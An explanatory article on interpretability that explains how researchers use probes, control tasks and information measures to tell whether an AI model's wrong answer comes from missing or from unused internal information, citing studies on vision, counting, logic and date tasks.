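# Telling missing information from unused information when an AI model fails

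## Missing information and unused information

When an AI model gives a wrong answer, the information it needed may be missing from its internal states, or it may be present but not affect the answer. The first kind of error is an *encoding failure*, and the second is a *readout failure*. The distinction comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, though psychologists and neuroscientists made similar distinctions earlier.

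*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example in which a vision-language model, which takes images and text together, is shown a photograph of a red traffic light and asked what colour the light is. It answers "green". Two different failures could produce this same answer. Nothing inside the model may have distinguished this light from a green one, or its internal states may have registered red but the steps that produce the answer did not use that information.

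The two failures need different repairs. If the model never registered red, it needs a better image encoder (the part that turns pixels into numbers) or more training data with lights like this one. If it did register red, a better encoder will do little, and the work should go into improving how the model finds the relevant evidence and uses it to answer.

### From input to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, explains to psychologists how they work. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through several dozen layers. For every position in the input, each layer computes a new list, called the *hidden state* at that layer and position. A mechanism called attention lets the state at one position draw on the states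 at earlier positions, but never on later ones. For images, an image encoder turns patches of the picture into lists of numbers, which the language model treats as extra tokens.

The model computes its answer from x, the hidden state at the last position after the final layer. It multiplies x by a matrix W, the *output head*, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result, z = Wx, is a list of scores (logits), and in the simplest setting the model emits the token with the highest score. With only two candidate answers, the choice depends only on the difference between their scores, the *logit margin*.

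Researchers can study the output head separately from the hidden states it decodes. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) takes a hidden state from one point in a model's training and decodes it with the output head from another. Since the state stays fixed, any change in the answer comes from the head.

To find out what a hidden state holds, researchers usually train a *probe*. They run the model on, say, a few thousand photographs of traffic lights, save the hidden states from one layer, and fit a small classifier that predicts "red" or "green" from those states. The model's weights do not change. If the classifier does well on photographs it was not fitted to, the colour can be recovered from the hidden states.

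### Encoded, decodable, used

Three words need exact meanings. Let M be the property of interest (the colour of the light) and h the hidden state.

- h *encodes* M if knowing h changes the probabilities of the values of M. In the language of information theory, the mutual information I(h; M) is above zero.
- M is *decodable* from h if some probe in a stated class, usually the linear ones, predicts M from h with an error below a stated limit.
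- The model *uses* the information about M in h if changing that information inside the model changes the model's output.

These definitions are close to those in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026), except for the definition of use. Su and Zhang test use by changing M in the world, such as by repainting the light, and checking whether the prediction shifts. A shift shows that the model depends on the colour, but not which hidden state carries that dependence. Locating a failure requires knowing which hidden state is involved, so the change has to happen inside the model.

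Encoding does not imply decodability. In Su and Zhang's example, M is a number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and the state holds only its square. The state reveals M's size, but 3 and −3 produce the same state, so no probe can predict M with less squared error than guessing zero every time. This could be called partial encoding, since the sign is missing. A cleaner example has two coordinates, a and b, each +1 or −1 at random, where the right answer is "yes" when they match and "no" when they differ. The pair fully determines the answer, but a linear probe still fails. If you plot the four combinations as the corners of a square, the "yes" corners are diagonally opposite each other, and no straight line separates them from the "no" corners.

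In biology, the signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that the format needs a lot of further processing before a simple decoder could extract it. They therefore treat carrying information, carrying it in a usable format, and actually using it as three separate aspects of a representation.

Being able to decode information from a model's state also does not show that the model uses it. Su and Zhang give the example of a state with two independent coordinates, M and Z, and a classifier that outputs the sign of Z. A probe can recover M perfectly by reading its coordinate, but changing M never changes the classifier's output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites similar experiments on human vision, in which researchers could decode an object's category from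 broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised the object.

The layers after h are not linear, so they can use information that a linear probe on h misses. If "decodable" means decodable by a linear probe, information can therefore be used without being decodable, and the three properties do not form a strict hierarchy with use at the top. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a failed linear probe does not establish that the information is absent.

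### Why mutual information is not enough

The definition of encoding above has a serious defect: almost everything passes it. The reason is the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. For any function t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

Each layer of a network is a function of the input, so no layer can contain more information about the right answer than the input does.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) works out the consequence for BERT, an early transformer language model. Suppose that no two sentences produce the same hidden states. This assumption is mild, since there are only countably many sentences and a continuum of possible states. Then someone with unlimited computing power could recover any sentence from its hidden states, so the hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar, for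 example, as the sentence itself. We know this without running any experiment. The same is true of a network with random weights, provided it also keeps its inputs distinct.

The information-theoretic standard is useless for diagnosing errors. The question "What is the capital of France?" already determines its answer in this sense, and so does any hidden state from which one could reconstruct the question. By that standard, encoding failures would hardly ever occur. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that research on probes should turn to "ease of extraction", though they did not define it.

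A definition had in fact appeared two months earlier. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set V of allowed predictors, for example all linear classifiers. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome) that any predictor in V can reach when it predicts Y from X. Let H_V(Y | ∅) be the lowest it can reach without X. The usable information, or V-information, that X holds about Y is the difference:

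I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, the usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, it can be far lower. In the example with the matching coordinates, both answers are equally likely without the state, so the surprise is 1 bit. The best logistic regression on the two coordinates still leaves 1 bit of surprise, so the usable information for that class is 0. A small network with one hidden layer can bring the surprise arbitrarily close to 0, so the usable information for that class is 1 bit.

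V-information is attractive because it does not obey the data-processing inequality, so processing data can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. The encrypted text has the same mutual information with the enemy's plans as the plain text, but almost no usable information for any realistic reader. Decryption creates usable information and, by their account, so does a network that turns raw pixels into features a linear classifier can handle.

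A claim that information is "in" a hidden state is incomplete unless it specifies which class of probes can extract it. Linear probes are the usual choice. They are well justified at the final layer, because the output head is also linear, but in the middle of the network the choice is more of a convention. Even at the final layer, V-information measures what the best probe in a class could extract, which may be more than the model's one output head extracts.

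### A toy model

A state with two numbers is enough to show the ways an answer can go wrong. Let the state be (h1, h2). When all is well, h1 is +1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no. h2 is +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin and has nothing to do with the question. The model answers yes when

w1·h1 + w2·h2 + c > 0

and no otherwise. The left-hand side plays the part of the logit margin between "yes" and "no". Suppose half the true answers are yes. The table gives the model's accuracy and that of the best possible probe on the state. It also gives the AUC of the model's score: the chance that a randomly chosen yes-case scores above a randomly chosen no-case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

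| Case | State and weights | Model's accuracy | Best probe | AUC of the score | If someone flips h1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working model | h1 correct; w1 = 1, w2 = 0, c = 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | Answer flips |
| Encoding failure | h1 random; same weights | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | Answer flips |
| Wrong direction | h1 correct; w1 = 0, w2 = 1, c = 0 | 50% | 100% | 0.5 | Nothing changes |
| Wrong threshold | h1 correct; w1 = 1, w2 = 0, c = 5 | 50% | 100% | 1.0 | Score moves between 4 and 6; answer stays yes |

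All three broken models are right half the time. In the encoding failure, no choice of w1, w2 and c helps, because the state doesn't contain the information needed. When the direction is wrong, new weights restore perfect accuracy. When the threshold is wrong, the weights can stay the same, and any c between −1 and 1 works.

Two entries in the last column need qualification. In the encoding failure, h1 entirely controls the answer but carries no information about the truth, so showing that part of the state drives the output does not show that it carries useful information. With the wrong threshold, the score responds to h1 but the answer doesn't, so whether the model "uses" h1 depends on which of them counts as output. A test of use has to specify which one it measures.

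Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, distinguish three failures: the evidence never reaches the language model, the hidden state holds the evidence but the answer scores do not express it, or the scores express it but the decision rule is bad. These correspond to the encoding failure, the wrong direction and the wrong threshold. In speech models that judge a speaker's emotion, they found both the second and the third.

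Their geometry explains how a full-sized output head can have a wrong direction. If a question offers four options, the choice depends only on the differences between four rows of W, which span just three dimensions of the hidden state. Information in the other dimensions cannot change the ranking of the options at that final step, even if a probe can read it easily. It can still matter in earlier layers, because later layers may move it into those three dimensions.

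Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use for yes-or-no judgments, distinguishes these faults. A wrong threshold is a problem with the *criterion*, which is how much evidence a judge requires before saying yes. A wrong direction is a problem with *sensitivity*, which is how well the judge's evidence separates the cases. Laubrock adds that when a model's scores rank the cases worse than chance would, the model is weighting the evidence in the wrong direction, and adjusting the threshold won't fix it. For example, with w1 = −1 and both w2 and c at zero, the toy model gets every case wrong and has an AUC of 0, which no shift of the criterion can produce.

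### Where to make the cut

"Present in the hidden states" leaves open which hidden states, and the verdict on a given error can change with the choice.

Whether information counts as missing or unused depends on where in the model we look for it. A model may have learned a fact in training and answer correctly when a question is phrased one way, yet show no trace of the fact in its hidden states when the question is phrased another way. The information is then missing from the hidden states, but it is stored in the weights and the model failed to retrieve it. Behavioural tests of stored facts are meant to detect such cases. More training data may be the wrong remedy here, even though the error is an encoding failure by the definition used for hidden states.

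In a vision-language model, one can similarly look for the information in the image encoder or in the language model. Suppose the encoder registers the red light, but the projection that passes the encoder's output to the language model loses that information. Someone who examines only the language model will report that the information is missing, while someone who examines the encoder will find it there and report that the model failed to use it.

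Information can also be present at one position and missing from another. When a prompt gives a text and then asks about it, the model produces its answer at the last position, and attention has to carry the relevant information there from the text. If that information never arrives, a probe can find it at the text's positions but not at the last one. This is a *routing failure*, a readout failure in which information held at one position or layer does not reach the state that produces the answer.

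Veikherman and colleagues made their cut at the image positions. In the models they studied, image tokens come before the question, so the states at these positions cannot depend on the question and hold only what the model took from the picture. With this cut, they estimated that the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. After allowing for mistakes by the probe, their lower bounds were 77.5% and 61.0%. The figures are high, but they depend on the choice of cut. If the researchers had looked only at the last position, any error in which the colour never reached that position would have counted as missing information.

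The trickiest case is an answer that the model should have worked out and didn't. *Reading Between the Dots* supplies one.

The 2026 paper includes questions that require a model to recall two numbers and add them. When two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, got such questions wrong, they had retrieved both numbers but not added them. Both numbers were recoverable from the models' hidden states, even more often than when the models answered correctly, but the sum was almost entirely absent. The sum was among the two top-ranked number tokens 10 to 16 times more often on correct answers than on wrong ones.

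An answer that the model never computed counts as missing, even when the input or the hidden states contain everything needed to derive it. If mutual information were the test, the sum of two numbers would count as present whenever both numbers were, because they determine it. A poorly chosen probe might lead to the same conclusion. Addition is linear, so if a state holds both numbers in linear form, a linear probe trained to predict the sum can add them itself and succeed even if the model never did. The probe must therefore be unable to perform the step that the model is suspected of skipping.

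### Older versions of the distinction

Psychologists faced this problem when studying forgetting. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, read lists of words to high-school students, giving the category name before each word or group of words ("weapons: bomb, cannon"). At the test, half the students got the category names as cues and half got a blank sheet. The data came from 929 students. On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, students with cues recalled 19.8 more words on average, 126% more than students without them. Both groups had heard the same list under the same conditions, so they must have stored the same information. The blank-sheet group still had many of the missing words in memory (the words were *available*) but could not retrieve them (they were not *accessible*).

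A cue can also help people guess, much as a probe can supply an answer of its own. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this on a list where the cues helped little. Guessing would have accounted for about 0.16 of a word, less than a tenth of the actual difference.

Research on human judgment arrived at a related split through the *lens model* of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, which, according to Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, owes its basic idea to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider. A judge estimates something out of direct view, such as tomorrow's weather, from cues such as today's temperature. The model separates how well each cue predicts the truth from how heavily the judge relies on it. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the standard equation. When the errors of the two sides are unrelated, it reduces to

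accuracy = G · R_e · R_s,

where accuracy is the correlation between judgment and truth. R_e is how well the cues predict the truth at all, G is how well the judge's weighting of the cues matches the right one, and R_s is how consistently the judge applies it. A low R_e resembles an encoding failure and a low G a wrong direction. Over 259 task environments the averages were 0.79 for R_e, 0.81 for G and 0.80 for R_s. Use of the cues covers both G and R_s, and their product averaged 0.66, so in these studies poor use of cues cost more accuracy than poor cues did. A wrong threshold would not show up, because adding a constant to every judgment leaves a correlation unchanged.

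Researchers can only infer a human judge's use of cues from the judgments. They can inspect a language model's hidden states, so Laubrock splits the judge's side into two lenses in series, one from the text to the internal state and one from the internal state to the answer.

Neuroscientists can also look inside the systems they study, within limits. *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception by Combining Statistics, Intervention, and Behavior* (Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes sensory coding from information readout. In its main example, two neurons both fire early for a green stimulus and late for a blue one, so the sum of their firing times, r1 + r2, reveals the colour. But the downstream circuit has no access to when the stimulus appeared. It can register only which neuron fired first, given by the difference r1 − r2, and the animal's choice follows that. Each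 neuron's activity therefore carries information about both the stimulus and the choice, yet none of the stimulus information helps the animal choose correctly. Finding both kinds of information in the same neurons is not enough to show that the animal uses the stimulus information to choose.

Panzeri and colleagues proposed checking trial by trial whether the animal does better when the neurons signal the right colour. This check is an improvement, but a neuron could pass it only because it receives a copy of a signal that drives the choice by another path. They therefore proposed setting the neuron's activity from outside, which breaks its tie to the other signal, and seeing whether the choice changes.

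## Measuring what a model encodes with probes

Before blaming a wrong answer on unused information, researchers have to show that the model encoded that information. Training a probe to test this is easy, and most of the work is ruling out other reasons the probe might succeed.

### A probing study step by step

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, probed for logical validity, meaning whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. They used 30 proof patterns, each written out in 20 subject areas, to get 600 sets of premises. Each set was paired with the conclusion that follows from it and with a foil that differed from that conclusion by one change in meaning, usually a negation. This gave 1,200 trials, half of them valid. The construction determines the labels, so nobody has to judge them.

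Villuri and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, read the premises and one conclusion and answer YES or NO. They saved its hidden states at the token where it gives its answer. In a model whose answers vary, a probe at that token could just detect the answer, so for larger models they used the last token of the prompt, before any answer exists.

The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state from a single layer. They trained it on 29 of the 30 patterns, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until every pattern had served as the test. Then they compared the probe with the model on the same trials. The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. The probe got 89.8% right, with an AUC of 0.964. (Most of this gap came from a misplaced decision threshold, which is a matter for the discussion of repairs.)

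### What success and failure mean

A linear probe fitted to 1,160 labelled trials can decode validity from this model's hidden states. But a probe can pass every control described below and still decode a feature that has no effect on the output.

A failed probe is harder to interpret because it can fail for many reasons. The researcher may have picked the wrong layer or position, or the information may be present in a form that a linear probe can't read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes a non-linear probe that recovered the syntax of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

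Switching to a more powerful probe doesn't settle what the model encodes, though. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out that a probe able to learn any function may succeed through its own power, whatever the hidden states are like. A powerful probe also needs more data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared probes in 72 settings with 300 examples each. Small neural networks did slightly worse than the linear probe in the typical setting, and beat it by more than 0.005 AUC in only four.

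The range of the probe's training data also matters. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how many words a list contains. A probe trained only on lists of 3 to 10 words never got the count right on lists of 11 to 15. When they left just one length out of the training data at a time, the probe was right more than 70% of the time on each missing length from 11 to 14. From the first test alone, someone might have concluded that the model doesn't encode counts above ten.

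A negative result is more convincing when other kinds of probe give the same result. In *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026), a linear probe on an image model, DINOv3, lost accuracy on the most intense physical conditions in the data, and so did a two-layer network and a small transformer. A negative result is also more convincing when the same probe succeeds where the model can do the task. In a second experiment by Villuri and colleagues, the model had to check where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. The probe's AUC was 0.70 on routes of two or three moves but 0.58, barely above guessing, on routes of four to six. The probe can evidently find such a signal when there is one, so its near-failure on the long routes is some evidence, though not proof, that the signal is missing there.

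### Did the probe learn the task itself?

With enough training data, a flexible probe can learn a task that the model never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model that predates the widespread use of transformers. For the *control task*, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so that "run" might always have tag 12. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

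A linear probe got 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the second could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut its accuracy on random tags to 80.6% but barely lowered its accuracy on parts of speech.

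Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses this.

High selectivity suggests that a probe hasn't memorised a property, but the probe may still be reading some other feature that goes along with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem by instead predicting the hidden states from a set of known features, to compare how much each feature contributes.

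Another problem is that control tasks assume the hidden states give no help with random labels. A state that makes a word easy to identify also makes its random tag easier to learn, so the control score depends on the state as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

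Random tags for words are of little use when the property belongs to something larger than a word, so the researcher has to work out what else the probe could memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position in the reasoning. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, by about 0.27 AUC on average.

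*Description-length probing* takes a different approach and measures how hard the probe has to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has the hidden states and their labels, while Bob has only the states. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and carry on to the end. With K possible labels and a first block of t labels, the total cost is

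L = t · log2 K − Σ log2 p(label | state),

where the sum runs over all later labels and p is the probability that the latest probe gives to the correct one. If the states lay the property out plainly, the probe learns it from a few examples and the later blocks are cheap. Random tags stay expensive because the probe has to learn them word by word.

The difference is clearest in ELMo's bottom layer, which represents each word without its context. A probe with two hidden layers got 93.7% accuracy on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random tags, so the layer seems to encode the random tags better. But the code was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. Voita and Titov tried ten probes of different sizes and depths on this layer. Accuracy was higher for the random tags with eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags with all ten.

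They also compared ELMo with an *untrained network*, a copy of ELMo with random weights in every layer above the bottom one. A probe for parts of speech was 95.7% accurate on this network and 97.8% accurate on the trained one. Without the comparison, a researcher might credit training with the whole 97.8%, when most of it comes from the words themselves. Code length separated the two networks more clearly, at 294 kilobits for the untrained network and 192 for the trained one. In one of Hewitt and Liang's comparisons, the probe was slightly more accurate on the untrained network than on ELMo's second layer (97.1% against 97.0%).

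### What the text gives away

When the answer is easy to guess from the wording of the prompt, a good probe score is weak evidence of what the model has worked out. Researchers can check for this by comparing the probe with a *text-only baseline*, a predictor that never sees the hidden states. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used prompt length as the baseline for predicting whether the model's code would pass its tests. The baseline had an AUC of 0.657, compared with 0.881 for the probe. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict which capabilities a query requires, using 220 queries with misleading wording. The probes got 79% right, while classifiers that saw only the text got about 62%.

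In the logic study, word overlap between premises and conclusion gave an AUC of 0.759, and a separate text encoder gave 0.642, both far below the probe's 0.964. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the model's input, the probe still had an AUC of 0.817, even though validity can't be judged without premises. Apparently, many foils simply sound less plausible than the true conclusions. For foils that keep the same words but swap the roles in a sentence, the AUC was 0.915 with premises and 0.592 without them. The result on these foils is much better evidence that the model had related the conclusion to its premises than the overall AUC is.

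When models write their own answers, the text contains far more clues to whether they are correct. Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusion and trained probes to predict whether it was correct. Their baseline used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. Two strong language models judged correctness. For a 4-billion-parameter model's answers, the ten features predicted the verdicts with an AUC of 0.947, against 0.818 for the hidden-state probe. Under a more lenient standard, the AUCs were 0.970 and 0.837. Adding the hidden states to the ten features didn't improve the predictions.

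These models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so anyone could tell an answer was bad by reading it.

The researchers made the problem worse when they labeled answers by keyword overlap instead of using judges. With these labels, the probe seemed to do about as well as the ten features (0.856 against 0.870). But keyword overlap depends partly on an answer's length and completeness, so any probe that picks up on length will appear to detect correctness. This false signal even carried over to new data. The hidden states may still contain knowledge in free generation, but a probe's success there is no evidence of it unless the probe beats a baseline that reads the answer. Villuri and colleagues therefore moved to questions with one-word answers.

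Another precaution is to hold out whole structures when splitting the data, as the logic study did with its proof patterns. Suppose that the true conclusion of one pattern is always a positive statement and its foil a negated one. If that pattern appears in both training and test data, the probe can learn to tell the two apart by the negation, without using any logic. Trials from the same pattern also tend to succeed or fail together, so Villuri and colleagues computed their margins of error by resampling patterns instead of single trials.

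The second is to choose the layer without looking at the test data. Probes on 30 layers that contain nothing relevant, each tested on 100 yes-or-no items, would have an expected accuracy of 50%. If their errors were independent, the best of the 30 would still score around 60% by luck. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other. Villuri and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the layer inside each round of cross-validation, using only the training patterns. All 30 rounds picked layer 18, and the result differed by at most 0.001 from the one obtained by choosing the layer with the test data included, though they couldn't have known that beforehand.

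### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

Even if a probe has passed all these controls, the number of items where the probe is right and the model is wrong is a misleading count of cases of unused information.

Ait Hou and colleagues asked seven models for the number of words in 520 lists, 40 for each length from 3 to 15, and trained a linear probe on each model's final layer to predict the true number. OLMo 2 32B, an open model, was right on 30.2% of the lists, and its probe was right on 96.2%. On 66.5% of the lists, the probe was right and the model was wrong. If the probe and the model erred independently of each other, the expected share would be the probe's accuracy times the model's error rate, or 0.962 × 0.698 = 0.67. For all seven models, the observed share was within about two percentage points of the expected one. The share therefore adds no information beyond the two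 accuracies, and it mostly reflects how often the model fails.

The match means that the probe does about as well on the model's errors as it does elsewhere, not that the information is missing. The probe's score on the errors alone is the figure that matters for telling missing information from unused information, and the table gives it for four of the models. The last column is for a second probe, trained to predict the number that the model actually wrote.

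| Model | Model's accuracy | Probe right, model wrong | Expected if independent | Probe's accuracy on errors | Probe for the written number, on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 30.2% | 66.5% | 67.1% | 95.3% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.5% | 51.5% | 52.4% | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70.4% | 25.2% | 27.3% | 85.1% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.7% | 9.8% | 10.8% | 86.4% | 44.1% |

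By raw count, unused information is nearly seven times as common in OLMo as in the largest Qwen model. The two probes' scores are much closer when only the models' errors are counted, at 95.3% and 86.4%.

For comparison, probes trained on shuffled labels were right about 7% of the time, and always guessing the most common true length among the errors would have been right 11% to 26% of the time. The probe for the written number checks whether the state mainly reflects the wrong answer the model is about to give. In all seven models, the true number was easier to decode than the wrong one. The contrast is weaker for OLMo and Llama, whose wrong answers cluster on a few numbers.

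I think a probe could still predict the count even if the model never counted anything. Common English words take about one token each, so the prompt's length nearly determines the count, and the probe could read that length instead. Shuffling the labels can't rule this out. Applying the probe to lists of random strings, which take about four times as many tokens per item, could help rule it out, but Ait Hou and colleagues tried this kind of transfer on only one model, Qwen 2.5 32B.

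The logic study shows that a probe can be much less accurate on a model's errors than it is overall. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 got 82 of the 1,200 trials wrong. Its probe was right on 95.0% of all trials, mostly ones that the model also got right. If the probe's accuracy didn't depend on whether the model was right, it would have been right on about 78 of the 82 errors. It was right on 52 (63.4%), while random guessing would average 41.

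### Bounding the share with an imperfect probe

Even a probe scored only on errors can miss evidence that is there or falsely detect evidence that isn't. Veikherman and colleagues worked out what we can still infer from an imperfect probe about the share of errors in which the model had the evidence but failed to use it.

Call this share μ. Everything that follows is about the model's errors only. Let d be the share of errors in which the probe detects evidence for the true answer. Now edit each photograph in two ways that leave the true answer unchanged, once to highlight the evidence and once to obscure it. Let d_h be the share of detections on the highlighted versions and n_o the share of non-detections on the obscured ones. The theorem states that

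1 − (1 − d) / n_o ≤ μ ≤ d / d_h.

It rests on an assumption with two parts:

- When the original state really contains the evidence, the probe detects it at least as often as it does on highlighted images, i.e. with a probability of at least d_h.
- When the original state really lacks the evidence, the probe stays negative at least as often as it does on obscured images, i.e. with a probability of at least n_o.

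The lower bound holds because the errors on which the probe detects no evidence include those that lack the evidence and that the probe correctly classifies as negative. By the second part of the assumption, these make up at least n_o(1 − μ) of all errors, so 1 − d ≥ n_o(1 − μ), and rearranging gives the bound. Similarly, d ≥ d_h · μ gives the upper bound.

Suppose the probe detects the evidence in 70% of errors. When the evidence is highlighted, the probe detects it 90% of the time, and when the evidence is obscured, the probe fails to detect it 80% of the time. Then μ is at least 1 − 0.30/0.80 = 0.625 and at most 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.78.

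Veikherman and colleagues applied this to LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 6,074 photographs and questions about the colour, material or shape of an object. Their probe, VELens, takes the hidden states at the image positions that cover the object and multiplies them by the model's output head, which ranks every word in the vocabulary. If the object is yellow, VELens computes how many rival colour words rank below "yellow". It does this at every layer, and a logistic regression turns the scores into a yes or no. A second probe checks whether the model has located the object, and the researchers attribute an error to unused evidence only if both probes are positive. Together the probes had an AUC of 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen.

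They obscured the evidence by adding moderate noise to the object and highlighted it by blurring everything else. The blurring had little effect. On LLaVA's errors, it raised detection only from 86.5% to 88.8%, so the upper bound is close to 1 and almost uninformative. The lower bounds given earlier, 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen, are the useful results.

They also ran a test that doesn't depend on the theorem. If the evidence is present but unused, directing the model's attention to the object should correct the answer more often than when the evidence is missing. They multiplied the attention weight on the object's region by about seven, relative to everything else, in every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had detected evidence and 12% of the others, but it also made just under 5% of the correct answers wrong. The difference supports the diagnosis, although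 three quarters of the errors with detected evidence stayed wrong. The two groups may also differ in other ways. For example, the errors with detected evidence may come from clearer photographs.

The argument for the assumption is that moderate noise leaves the object recognisable, so some evidence often survives. A probe should stay negative more often when there is no evidence at all than under moderate noise, which would make the lower bound conservative.

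But it might fail if the model recognises a fire engine without registering its colour. The hidden state may still favour "red" because fire engines usually are red, and the probe would then be positive even though the model never took the colour from the picture. Noise that hides the colour can also make the fire engine harder to recognise, which would remove this false positive. The probe would then be negative more often on noisy images than on clean ones where the evidence is truly missing, and the lower bound would be too high. The probe also tests only for evidence of the true answer. Unlike the probe for the written number in the counting study, it doesn't check whether the hidden state supports the model's wrong answer just as well.

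The published estimates are that 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's involve unused evidence. By a rough calculation, the true share for LLaVA would be below half only if the probe raised false alarms on more than about 69% of the errors that lack the evidence. For Qwen, the threshold is only 40%. A false-alarm rate above 69% seems unlikely for a probe this accurate. I'm less sure about Qwen, since errors probably include many of the hardest photographs. For questions about colour, one could estimate the false-alarm rate by running the probe on black-and-white copies of the photographs, where any "red" it detects must come from something other than colour.

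## Probes that read features the model does not use

In the late 2010s, researchers often probed a model for properties that seemed relevant to its task, and treated a successful probe as a clue to what the model relied on. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this inference by training models on tasks where the property could not help.

Ravichander and colleagues trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. To make tense useless for this task, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They trained comparison models on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both sets of models for the tense of new sentences. For one recurrent network (a design older than the transformer), the probe got 82.8% right after past-tense training and 82.9% after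 ordinary training. Guessing gets 50%. Across four kinds of model and three properties, the two scores were never more than three points apart. The probe's training and test sentences shared no words tied to the property, so the probe can't have relied on memorised words, the problem that control tasks are meant to catch.

Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When the vectors started out random and the full training data was used, the same network's score for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, varying tense in the training data made little difference.

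In a last experiment, the models judged whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings, and probes could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states encoded it less well, so spare capacity may be part of the reason models keep information they don't need.

### Removing the dates a probe can read

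A harder case is a question whose answer does depend on the decoded property. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) asked language models questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" (the answer is 99). Their main model, Gemma 2 2B, got 42% of the questions right. It is a small open model from Google with 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in each hidden state.

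The probe placed the date on a circle, so that 31 December sits next to 1 January. For day t of the year, it predicted sin(2πt/365) and cos(2πt/365) from the hidden state, using a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The data were 3,650 prompts, ten wordings for each day of the year. At layer 1 the probe reached an R² of 0.981, where 1 is perfect.

Fadnavis and colleagues then removed the probe's directions while the model answered duration questions. If the rows of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors along the directions to remove, the operation replaces each hidden state x with

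x − UᵀUx.

Removing those directions means setting the state's components along them to zero and leaving everything else unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, while removing four random directions lowered it by 0.04 points on average. But removing four other directions at the same layer lowered accuracy from 42% to 0%.

### How the search for the causal subspace works

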